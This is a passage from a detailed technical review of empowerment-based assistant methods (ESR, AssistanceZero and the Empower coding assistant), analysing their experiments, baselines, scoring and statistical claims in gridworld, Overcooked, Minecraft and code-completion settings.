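The original version had two blocks, and Myers, Ellis and colleagues added versions with five, seven and ten. Extra blocks make the human more likely to be boxed in and increase the number of situations the assistant has to handle. On a 5×5 board, the size used in the paper's training illustration, there are 253 ways to place two blocks after the human and the goal are placed, and more than 1.1 million ways to place ten.

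The results are averages over 20 training runs, each with a different random seed. Each run took about 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### The competing assistants

ESR had four competitors in the gridworld:

- **AvE** estimates the human's empowerment from random rollouts.
- **Goal inference**, also from Du and colleagues, works out which square the human is heading for and helps them get there. Unlike ESR, it has a world model, meaning that it knows the rules that determine the next state.
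- **Reward inference** estimates the human's reward function with a method called IQ-Learn, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2021.
- **Random** picks its actions by chance.

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods alternate between guessing a reward function and working out how a person with that reward would behave. IQ-Learn avoids the alternation by learning the human's Q-values directly from their behaviour. It assumes that the human picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The Q-values then imply a reward:

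r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

V(s′) is the value of the next state, so subtracting its discounted average from Q(s, a) leaves the reward for the action itself.

If the human goes left at the junction 95% of the time, IQ-Learn would assign going left a value ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than going right, so an assistant trained on the inferred reward would have a strong incentive to keep the left-hand route clear. Under ESR, by contrast, the same habit cuts the human's effective empowerment from 0.368 to 0.080 nats, which gives the assistant less incentive to help at the junction. Reward inference should therefore do well when the human consistently wants one thing.

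### Gridworld results

With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached about the same reward, but ESR took longer. This is probably because AvE can estimate empowerment from the first step by running its simulator, while ESR must first train its networks.

With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more reward than AvE, which earned less than the random assistant. According to Myers, Ellis and colleagues, goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, without final scores, so it is hard to say how large ESR's lead was.

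It is also unclear which of two differences between the methods explains why ESR beat AvE. ESR replaces random rollouts with a contrastive estimate, and it measures influence under the human's actual behaviour. AvE might count it as an improvement if an assistant cleared the space around the human by pushing blocks onto the route to the goal. An ESR assistant has more reason to keep that route clear because the human usually takes it.

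Either difference could explain the result. Researchers could separate them by training an assistant on a rollout-based estimate of effective empowerment and comparing it with ESR. In the gridworld, Myers, Ellis and colleagues measured the human's reward, not the accuracy of the empowerment estimates, though they present the experiment as evidence that contrastive representations estimate empowerment well. Song and colleagues' comparison with direct counts is a closer test of accuracy.

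The gridworld also suits an assistant that ignores the human's goal. The human does all the walking, and the assistant can only move blocks. A block that traps the human is a problem wherever they want to go, so the assistant can often help without knowing the goal.

### Overcooked and its simulated cook

In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it onto a dish and carry it to a serving counter. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes two kinds of coordination the game requires. The players have to divide up the work, so that they don't both fetch a dish for the same soup, and avoid bumping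 into each other.

The standard version has five kitchen layouts, and the ESR results cover three:

- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each player a separate area with access to everything needed to make soup. The pots are between the two areas, and each player is closer to some things than to others.
- **Coordination Ring** has a narrow path around a central counter, so players who meet head-on block each other.
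- **Cramped Room** puts both players in one small space, where they collide easily.

One of the missing layouts, Forced Coordination, would have been an especially useful test. It separates the players and neither can make a soup alone, so the human scores nothing unless the assistant helps.

In Overcooked, the networks receive only grids that mark where the players, pots, onions and other objects are. Myers, Ellis and colleagues call the task image-based, although it uses no camera images. The input is much larger than the gridworld's but much simpler than video of a real kitchen.

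The simulated human comes from Laidlaw and Dragan's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022). It was built by behavioural cloning: a network is trained on recordings of people to predict what a person would do next, then plays by acting on its predictions. It has no explicit goal, so it makes soup only because the people in the recordings did.

A cloned player can make a small mistake that leads to a situation missing from the recordings, where its predictions are worse and further mistakes are more likely. In Minecraft experiments that show how much this can matter, Laidlaw and colleagues trained cloned builders on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The best of these predicted people's individual actions more accurately than any other model they tried, but after ten minutes it had completed only 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. If the Overcooked human has a similar weakness,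 some of ESR's benefit may come from helping the program recover from mistakes that a person would avoid.

### Overcooked scores

The table gives the average reward with each assistant. The paper does not label the ± values, but they are probably standard errors, as in its gridworld plots. It gives no ± value for the random assistant.

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
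|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
| Random | 59.36 | 6.02 | 69.26 |
| Reward inference | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 39.24 ± 0.35 |
| AvE | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.13 ± 1.31 |

ESR has the highest average in every layout. In Cramped Room, the human earned 93% less with AvE than with a random assistant, so the paper understates how badly AvE did when it describes it as no better than random. An assistant that stayed out of the way without helping would not do that much damage, so the AvE assistant was probably blocking the human or interfering with the cooking.

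Reward inference beat random actions only in Asymmetric Advantages, and by less than 2%. It was about equal to random in Coordination Ring and 43% worse in Cramped Room. This is surprising because Overcooked should be an easy case for reward inference, since the human's goal in every game is to serve soup. An assistant trained to pursue that goal should have been able to beat random actions. The poor scores suggest that something went wrong in this implementation, either in recovering the reward or in training on it.

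Random actions are therefore the more demanding comparison in two of the three layouts. ESR's gains over each baseline are:

| Layout | Gain over reward inference | Gain over random | Gap to reward inference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 19% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 41% | 40% | 3.4 |
| Cramped Room | 133% | 32% | 12.7 |

The most impressive figure, 133%, mostly reflects how badly reward inference did in Cramped Room. Against random, the gain in that layout is 32%.

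The last column gives each gap divided by its combined standard error. The Cramped Room results average 15 seeds and the Coordination Ring results only five, but both gaps are large enough to be convincing. The paper does not give the number of seeds for Asymmetric Advantages, where the gap of 2.2 standard errors would be barely significant at the usual 5% level with 15 seeds and not significant with five.

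An assistant that helps on average can also fail to help in some runs. In Cramped Room, a standard error of 4.08 over 15 seeds implies that individual runs typically differ from the average by about 16 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in twelve would produce an ESR assistant that scores below the random assistant's average.

### What the scores mean in soups

Overcooked papers score the game in different ways. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, each soup earns the team 20 points, which is the usual value. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) gives a reward of 1 per dish. The ESR paper does not specify its scale, but if a soup is worth 20 points and nothing else counts, the scores convert as follows:

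| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cramped Room | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

On this scale, ESR adds about one soup per game in Cramped Room compared with random. In Coordination Ring, its 40% gain is over a very low score. It amounts to about one extra soup every eight games, and most games would end without any soup.

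The table also lacks the human's score with an assistant that does nothing, which would make these numbers easier to interpret. In Asymmetric Advantages the human can cook alone, so the 59.36 points with a random assistant may be close to what the human would earn without help. In Cramped Room, a motionless assistant could be in the way, while a random one keeps moving. Without this score, readers cannot tell how much of ESR's advantage comes from helping and how much from getting in the way less.

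The other missing comparison is an assistant trained directly on the game's reward, which would show how much help is possible with this human in these kitchens. If such an assistant scored 95 in Cramped Room, ESR's 91.33 would be close to the best achievable, but if it scored 200, ESR would be missing most of the available benefit.

### The onion and the pot

Myers, Ellis and colleagues illustrate the learned behaviour with a scene from Coordination Ring. The kitchen has two pots, one nearly full and one empty. The assistant waits for the human to put an onion in the empty pot, then adds an onion to the same pot.

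They explain this as the assistant following the human's lead. By adding to the pot the human chose, the assistant brings that pot closer to producing a soup, so the human's onion has more effect on what happens next than if the assistant had used the other pot.

This explanation fits the objective, but the behaviour may not be the best way to make soup. The other pot was nearly full, so filling it would probably have started a soup cooking sooner. An assistant trained on the game's score might have done that first. This is also a single example, and the paper does not report how often the assistant follows the human or simply uses the nearest pot.

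### A stronger goal-inferring assistant

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant from Laidlaw and colleagues, is strong evidence that inferring goals can work well in complex environments, despite the weak reward-inference scores here.

The assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions, although usually only a small number are valid at any moment. The human and the assistant share a reward of +1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each mistake.

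Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It learned to build a house when given the plan, but was almost no help without it. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place very few. The simulated human needed 203 actions with the first PPO assistant and 200 alone. After several improvements to the training, the best PPO version reduced this to 191, still well above the 158 with AssistanceZero.

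AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions:

- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the human will do next
- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come

A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose among them. The assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO version.

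The PPO assistant was nearly useless and the AssistanceZero assistant clearly helped, although both had the same goal, human and environment. A goal-inferring assistant can therefore perform poorly because of its training algorithm, which could also explain the IQ-Learn assistant's poor result in Overcooked.

AssistanceZero can also use the human's earlier corrections. If the human removes one block from a wall that is too high, AssistanceZero can infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks. An ESR assistant chooses its action from the current state alone, so it cannot use an earlier correction unless the state still shows it.

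The Minecraft researchers also tested their assistant with real people, which Myers, Ellis and colleagues did not do. Each participant built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant, and with an assistant that imitated recordings of the expert. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale:

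| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. This result depended partly on training with a better simulated human, which Laidlaw and colleagues made by combining behavioural cloning with a search for actions that would complete the house. The simulated human completed 75% of the house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that real people managed.

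Training AssistanceZero requires example goals and a realistic model of how people pursue them, while ESR needs neither. AssistanceZero also isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* describes it as performing well in practice but leaves open the problem of designing a provably optimal algorithm for general assistance games.

### No direct comparison so far

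As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare ESR with AssistanceZero or another strong goal-inferring assistant on the same task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include ESR or AvE as baselines in their AssistanceZero experiments. Scores can't be compared across papers either, because ESR was tested on moving blocks and making soup with simulated humans, while AssistanceZero was tested on helping to build houses.

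The closest comparison is in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which trains assistants to maximize empowerment or infer goals in the same 5×5 gridworlds. It estimates empowerment by sampling three-step rollouts, so it does not test ESR's contrastive estimator. Its main results concern the effect on a bystander, not which assistant helps the human more.

Recent Overcooked research has mostly focused on other methods. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares its assistant with standard multi-agent reinforcement learning, behavioural cloning and two systems based on language models. The comparisons use zero-shot coordination, in which an assistant works with a partner it did not train with. ESR has not been shown to pass this harder test, because its assistant learned with a particular simulated human and the ESR paper reports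 no results with a different one.

Three of the ESR researchers have since worked on scaling up empowerment, using an agent's influence over its own future instead of a human's. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in environments including Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft where each observation contains 1,345 numbers. Early in training, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night when enemies appeared. Like ESR, the method uses an InfoNCE loss, which is some evidence that contrastive estimates of influence can work in larger environments than Overcooked.

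Two of the adjustments that made it work could matter for assistants too. In Crafter, the researchers measured influence only over the agent's inventory, because the agent could otherwise have gained empowerment by controlling its own health, for example by learning ways to lower it. In the continuous environments, networks trained to estimate influence separately for each starting state tended to memorise those states, and a looser estimate that did not separate them worked better. An ESR assistant in a similarly large environment might face both problems, but these experiments did not include a human to assist.

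The ESR and AssistanceZero code is public, so the two methods can be compared directly. Minecraft house-building would be a demanding test for ESR because removing obstacles is only a small part of the job. An assistant can do some useful work, such as digging a foundation, with little knowledge of the plan, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing what the person wants.

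## From contrastive estimates to coding assistants

Programming, like building a house in Minecraft, involves some steps that anyone would do the same way and others that depend on what the person wants. After the first half of a line that reads a number from the input, the second half is nearly certain, but the programmer chooses which algorithm comes next. Ellis, Myers and colleagues built a coding assistant around this difference in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025). Their method, Empower, fine-tunes a language model to complete text that a language model can easily predict and then stop, which leaves the decisions to the programmer.

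All five ESR researchers worked on Empower with Jens Tuyls. Empower keeps effective empowerment but limits it to a single step. It replaces the contrastive estimator with a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a language model gives to a piece of text. Empower doesn't train φ, φ′ or ψ, and has no counterpart to the reward ESR computes for its assistant. Its results are evidence about the objective, but they don't test the estimator from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*.

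### Suggestions as assistance

The state is the text of the program so far. Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In each round, the assistant suggests tokens to add to the end of the program. The programmer can accept the suggestion, reject it, or finish and submit the program for testing. After accepting or rejecting, the programmer writes some code and the next round begins. GitHub Copilot and similar tools work similarly.

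Only the programmer knows what the program is for. The assistant's prompt contains the code and an instruction to infer what the programmer wants next, but no problem statement. This is the same assistance problem as in the tasks with blocks and onions, except that the assistant works with text.

An assistant that writes too much has to guess at decisions the programmer hasn't made yet. The programmer then has to read the guess and either reject it or accept it and delete the wrong part. If the assistant writes too little, the programmer has to type predictable code by hand.

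ESR's objective gives the assistant a reason to stop after the predictable tokens and before the programmer's choice. Suppose three fully predictable tokens come before a token that determines which of two algorithms the program uses, and the programmer is equally likely to pick either. The choice is worth 1 bit, the unit in which Empower sets its threshold. If each token counts as one step and γ = 0.9, a programmer who types everything has a discounted total of 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 bits. If the assistant writes the three predictable tokens, the programmer makes the choice immediately and the total is 1 bit. If the assistant also writes the fourth token, the programmer has no influence over the choice.

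Empower looks for text that would carry little influence if the programmer wrote it, and trains the assistant to write that text for the programmer. It does this without calculating the sum.

### From influence to predictability

Write ℓ for the text so far, x for the programmer's next token and ℓ⁺ for the future state. Empower sets γ = 0, so ℓ⁺ is always the very next state. The programmer's effective empowerment is then

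I(x; ℓ⁺ | ℓ) = H(x | ℓ) − H(x | ℓ⁺, ℓ) ≤ H(x | ℓ)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the token after seeing the future state. Entropy can't be negative when the list of possible tokens is finite, so removing this term can't make the expression smaller.

The entropy of a choice is an upper limit on its influence. If the programmer types a closing bracket 98% of the time and a comma otherwise, the entropy is about 0.14 bits, so the choice can't have more than 0.14 bits of influence on anything that follows. The entropies of successive tokens add up, so the same argument applies to a whole suggestion.

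Ellis and colleagues present the entropy as an upper bound on influence, but with γ = 0 it is exact. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so anyone who sees that state knows which token the programmer chose. The second term is therefore zero, and influence equals entropy, which measures only how unpredictable the token is. In the simulated experiments, the programmer can't change earlier code, so the same would be true for later states.

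This becomes a problem when unpredictable text has no consequences. Suppose a programmer needs a name for a loop counter and is equally likely to use "i" or "k". The entropy of the choice is 1 bit, and the name stays in the text, so its influence over the text is also 1 bit. But the choice has no influence over what the program does. An even choice between "<" and "<=" also has 1 bit of influence over the text, and it can determine whether the program gives correct answers.

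Low entropy therefore guarantees that the programmer has little influence over the program's text or behaviour, but high entropy guarantees influence only over the text. A coding assistant that treats high entropy as influence over behaviour may stop at a variable name it could have filled in, but this error is fairly minor because the programmer only has to type one character.

The measure also does not depend on whether the result is what the person meant, as in the example of the junction with swapped exits. If a faulty editor swapped every "<" and ">", the programmer's measured influence would stay the same.

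### Estimating the entropy from one token

Entropy is the average of −log π(x | ℓ), where π is the programmer's true probability of writing each token. Nobody knows π, so Ellis and colleagues make two substitutions. They use a language model's probability, π̂, in place of π, and they use the one token that the programmer actually wrote in place of the average:

H(x | ℓ) ≈ −log π̂(x | ℓ)

The first substitution can only overestimate the entropy on average, because the mean of −log π̂ over the programmer's choices equals the true entropy plus the KL divergence between π and π̂, which is never negative. A language model that predicts the programmer badly will therefore make the text look less predictable than it is, and the assistant will tend to stop early.

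The second substitution has no such guarantee. Suppose that at some point the programmer writes "for" 85% of the time and "while" 15% of the time, and that the language model has these probabilities exactly right. The entropy is 0.61 bits, but the estimate is 0.23 bits when the programmer writes "for" and 2.74 bits when they write "while". With the threshold of 0.32 bits that Ellis and colleagues used in their simulations, only the first case counts as predictable. A rule that used the true entropy would stop in both cases.

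The estimate measures how surprising the programmer's choice was, which isn't quite the same as how open the choice was. Out of 100 such points in the training data, 85 would train the assistant to write "for" and 15 would train it to stop. The assistant could therefore learn to make a common choice for the programmer even where other programmers would choose differently. Ellis and colleagues call the estimate a rough approximation and justify it by its results.

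The language model replaces the contrastive networks because it can output the probabilities directly. ESR learns ratios because a probability over every possible game screen is too hard to normalise. A language model picks its next token from a fixed vocabulary, so normalising is routine. This works for Empower because it uses only the next state. EELMA, which also works on text, keeps the contrastive scores because it estimates how actions affect observations further ahead.

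### Where a suggestion stops

For each starting point in a program, Empower finds the longest stretch of the programmer's own text whose score stays below a threshold η:

i* = the largest i for which −log π̂(next i tokens | ℓ) < η

The probability of several tokens in a row is the product of their individual probabilities, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so every token uses up part of a budget of η. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60:

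| Token | Probability | Cumulative probability | Cumulative score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.951 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.542 | 0.884 |

If the cumulative probability must stay above 0.80, the assistant trains on a three-token suggestion. Judging by the language model's probabilities, the programmer's intentions start to matter at the fourth token.

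A suggestion can also end when no single token is hard to predict, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the limit of 0.80 allows only two tokens, since 0.9³ is 0.729. At 0.99 per token, it allows 22.

The value of η depends on the base of the logarithm. Ellis and colleagues describe the condition as a cumulative likelihood greater than 2^(−η), which uses base 2. Their simulations used η = 0.32, and 2^(−0.32) is 0.801, so the assistant trains on completions with a combined probability of at least about 80%. With natural logarithms, the default in most machine-learning software, the same η would give a threshold of e^(−0.32), or 0.726. The four-token example ends at the same token with either base, but a run of tokens with probability 0.9 each would be three tokens long instead of two. The round figure of 80% suggests that Ellis and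 colleagues intended base 2, but anyone who reimplements the method should check which base the code uses.

Ellis and colleagues apply the rule once, before training. They start with 4,138 programming problems from the competition website Codeforces and one attempted solution to each. They take an opening portion of each solution as the state, use the rule to find where the predictable text ends, and fine-tune the assistant to produce that text. The trained assistant has to recognise where to stop without seeing what the programmer would have written.

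Two details of this procedure affect what the assistant learns. First, the language model that scores the text isn't given the problem statement. If it were, it might be able to predict the central steps of the solution too, and the rule would let the assistant write them. Without the problem statement, text is predictable only if it follows from the existing code or from common habits. Second, Ellis and colleagues use the assistant's own model, before any fine-tuning, as the scorer. A stronger scorer would probably predict more of each program at the same threshold, so what counts as the programmer's decision depends partly on the scorer.

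The rule also never checks whether code is correct, so the method needs no test results or human ratings, which is a large practical advantage. A mistake that many programmers make can be as predictable as correct code. The "human" text in these experiments came entirely from Gemma-3-27B-it, a language model from Google, and Ellis and colleagues kept its wrong solutions along with the right ones.

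### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants on 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of competitive programming problems. They used only recent problems so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Gemma-3-27B-it simulated the programmer in the main experiments. A second set used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead, with new training solutions written by that model. The assistants were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

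The assistant was the smaller model in every pairing. A programmer working with a weaker assistant has good reason to prefer one that leaves the hard parts alone. The results may differ for an assistant that is better at programming than the person it helps.

The simulated programmer read the problem and could write up to 10 tokens per turn, for at most 50 rounds. For each suggestion, it wrote down its thoughts and then chose to accept, reject or finish. Its instructions were to accept any suggestion that introduced no bugs and either helped solve the problem or improved the code, and never to reject one for being minor or short. These instructions favour assistants that make short suggestions. So does the rule against editing earlier code, because a programmer who accepts a long suggestion with one wrong line cannot fix that line.

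Empower competed with two groups of baselines:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the assistant on the next stretch of the programmer's text, whatever it contains. SFT-10 and SFT-20 use the next 10 or 20 tokens, and SFT-RAND uses a random length between 1 and 30.
- **Base** is the model without fine-tuning. Base-10 and Base-20 cap its suggestions at 10 or 20 tokens.

The main measure is Pass@1, the share of problems for which the finished program passes every test. The table compares Empower with whichever baseline did best in each pairing:

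| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.070 (SFT-20) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 0.178 | 0.101 (SFT-10) |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 0.170 | 0.101 (SFT-10) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.170 (Base) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.198 (Base-10) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 0.249 | 0.174 (Base-10) |

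Empower has the highest score in all six pairings. In the fifth, the gap of 0.020 is smaller than its standard error, so the two methods may be equally good. The other gaps range from about 2.9 to 4.9 standard errors. The standard errors are only slightly larger than 554 independent pass-or-fail results would give, so they probably reflect the choice of problems and not differences between training runs.

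The comparison with SFT isolates the stopping rule best, because both methods train the same model on the same solutions and differ in where each completion ends. Shorter suggestions alone don't seem to explain Empower's lead, since SFT-10 did better than SFT-20 in four pairings and worse in two, and the difference was never more than 0.020. A version of SFT with the same mix of lengths as Empower but shuffled stopping points remains untested. Comparing Empower with that version would show how much of its lead comes from stopping in the right place.

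SFT was also a weak baseline in some settings. With the Llama programmer, eight of the nine SFT assistants scored below the same model without fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a fixed-length completion often runs past a decision, so the assistant learns to guess at choices that depend on a problem it hasn't seen.

Neither table gives a score for a programmer working alone. Under these rules that programmer could write at most 500 tokens, so an assistant might help just by adding length. It might also do harm by introducing mistakes that the programmer can't remove. Without that score, the tables don't show whether Empower raised the programmer's success rate or only lowered it less than the other assistants did. The tables also leave out Base-20, the baseline in the later user study.

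### Counting the programmer's effort

Pass@1 doesn't measure how much work an assistant saves the programmer, and acceptance rates can be misleading. With the Llama programmer, Base-10 had a higher acceptance rate than Empower for all three assistant models. The gap was largest with Llama-3.1-8B. The programmer accepted 53.7% of Base-10's suggestions and 31.7% of Empower's, but solved far fewer problems with Base-10.

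Ellis and colleagues therefore introduced the discounted pass rate (DPR), which combines success and effort. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

The score counts the tokens the programmer reads in the assistant's suggestions and the tokens the programmer writes. Writing a token adds as much to the exponent as reading five. If the programmer solves a problem after reading 300 tokens and writing 200, the exponent is 30 + 100 = 130 and the score is 0.878. If the assistant had shown 1,000 tokens instead of 300, the score would be 0.819.

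Empower had the highest DPR in every pairing. With Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma programmer, for example, it scored 0.150, while the best baselines reached 0.057. The lead comes from solving more problems, since the average score per solved problem (DPR divided by Pass@1) was lower for Empower than for Base-10 in all six pairings. With Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama programmer, this average was 0.74 for Empower and 0.81 for Base-10. The difference may be partly because the extra problems that Empower's programmer solved were harder and needed longer programs.

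### The 192% figure

The abstract of the October 2025 version claims that Empower increased the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline. The tables in the same version don't support this. Averaged over the three assistant models, the gains in Pass@1 are:

| Baseline | Gemma programmer | Llama programmer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-20 | 117% | 98% |
| SFT-10 | 109% | 88% |
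| SFT-RAND | – | 88% |

The 192% figure may come from a single result. With Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama programmer, Pass@1 rose from 0.097 with SFT-20 to 0.282 with Empower, a gain of 191%. The figure could also come from confusing "192% of" with "192% more than", since Empower's scores with the Llama programmer average 1.91 times those of the SFT baselines. Both explanations are guesses.

The 192% claim is no longer in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, although it is still on the project's website. A gain of roughly 90% to 120% would still be large, but the baselines used for comparison often did worse than an untrained model. Against the best baseline in each pairing, the gains range from 10% to 151%.

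### The user study

Eighteen people tried two assistants in a code editor. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes on it with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random and hidden from the researcher.

The two assistants were Empower and Base-20, both using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ellis and colleagues chose them after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer Base-20 and a version of Empower with η = 4.

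That threshold is much looser than the one in the simulations. With η = 4, the cumulative probability only has to stay above 2^(−4), or 6.25%, instead of 80%. In the four-token example, the assistant would now include the token with a probability of 0.60 and continue. At 0.9 per token, a training completion could be 26 tokens long instead of two. Ellis and colleagues' description of an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more" fits the simulated version better than the one people used.

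Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, meaning it is the probability that at least 14 people would choose Empower if everyone chose at random. The two-sided p-value, which also counts outcomes where at least 14 choose the other assistant, is 0.031. This is still below the usual 5% level, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer Empower runs from 52% to 94%. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.240). The clearest result was that 17 of the 18 ranked Empower as the assistant whose work they had to delete less often.

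The editor also recorded what people did. The rows marked "calculated" multiply the reported averages:

| | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions accepted per person (calculated) | about 17 | about 21 |
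| Characters shown per person (calculated) | about 9,100 | about 27,400 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher, but because it made 38% fewer suggestions, people accepted fewer of them in total. Empower reduced the amount of text people had to look at by two thirds. Over 15 minutes, Base-20 showed a new suggestion about every three seconds, and people ignored or rejected almost 94% of them. Many participants may have preferred Empower simply because it interrupted them less.

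People deleted fewer characters of Empower's text than of Base-20's, but this doesn't by itself show that Empower's text was more accurate, because the count doesn't adjust for length. If accepted suggestions were about as long as the average suggestion, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from Base-20. They may have accepted mostly shorter suggestions, in which case these percentages are too low and the comparison between them could change.

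The acceptance result has a p-value of 0.0002. A test that treats all the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent gives about the same value, so Ellis and colleagues probably used such a test. But suggestions to the same person on the same problem aren't independent, because someone who rarely presses the accept key will reject hundreds in a row. The evidence for a difference in acceptance is therefore weaker than the p-value implies.

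### What the user study leaves open

A baseline with suggestions about as short as Empower's would have helped to separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of brevity. Base-10, which was already in the simulations, would have been an easy choice. Base-20's suggestions averaged 82 characters, so a cap of 10 tokens would probably have given about 41, close to Empower's 43.6. A stricter comparison would also match how often suggestions appear, by hiding some of Base-10's at random. If people still preferred Empower, the reason would have to be where its suggestions start and stop.

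Participants worked on the same problem three times, which also limits how far their preference generalizes. They had already spent up to 25 minutes on it when they started using the first assistant, and up to 40 when they started using the second, so most probably knew what they wanted to write. At that stage, an assistant that finishes the current line is more useful than one that distracts them by proposing a different approach. Someone facing a new problem may prefer the one that proposes an approach. Randomizing the order keeps this from favouring whichever assistant came second, but the study still doesn't measure how people would rate either assistant at the start of a task.

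The study measured what people preferred and how they handled suggestions. Ellis and colleagues report no difference in how many participants solved the problem or how quickly they solved it, so the evidence linking Empower to success comes from the simulated programmers.

### Missing rivals and related methods

Ellis and colleagues motivate Empower by arguing that two common ways to train assistants, imitating experts and reinforcement learning on an inferred reward, often produce agents that complete tasks on their own. The SFT baselines represent imitation. No baseline infers a reward or learns from people's preferences between suggestions. The experiments therefore show that a predictability rule can beat fixed-length imitation, but not that it beats an assistant that tries to work out what the programmer wants, which was ESR's original claim.

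*CollabLLM* (2025) trains one such assistant, a language model that works with a user over several turns of conversation. The method simulates how the conversation might continue, estimates how much each response contributes in the long run, and uses that estimate as a reward. The trained model tries to find out what the user intends. A coding assistant trained this way might ask whether the input can be empty before it writes anything, while an Empower assistant can only stop and wait for the programmer to decide.

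Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* describes a coding assistant built on assistance games, which runs on the user's own computer and learns from their work. It is meant to adapt to one person, while Empower's training data can come from any programmer. Text that is routine for most people may be a deliberate choice for a particular user. Because this is a company's account of its own product, it is evidence that Gensyn has built a goal-inferring coding assistant, but not that the assistant works better than Empower.

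*From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) starts from the same observation as Empower, that a completion model shouldn't guess where the text is uncertain. Its method, Adaptive Placeholder Completion, leaves a gap there for the user to fill and continues with the structure around it. In the four-token example, Empower would stop after the third token even if the tokens after the fourth were easy to predict, while a placeholder for the fourth would let the assistant write those later tokens too.

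The placeholder method also derives its threshold from the user's editing effort. Suppose filling a placeholder takes the programmer one unit of effort, replacing a wrong guess takes three, and a correct guess takes none. Guessing a token with a probability of 0.60 takes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units on average, so the placeholder is better. At 0.95, guessing takes 0.15 units on average and is the better choice. The paper proves that placeholders take less effort on average when entropy is above a certain threshold. The model learns to produce placeholders through supervised fine-tuning, then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward based on editing effort.

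Empower's rule doesn't include the user's effort or the value of a decision, so the threshold η has to be chosen separately. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in the simulations and 4 with people, and these values imply very different views of how much an assistant should write. A threshold based on effort and decision value would at least make that choice explicit, though someone would still have to measure how much a wrong guess sets back a real programmer.

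## Where measured influence and the human's interests part

A predictable choice carries little measured influence, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses this bound to decide which text an assistant should write for a programmer. The same bound is an objection to ESR, which rewards the assistant for the human's influence, because a person who knows exactly what they want is also predictable and so has little measured influence.

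### People who know what they want

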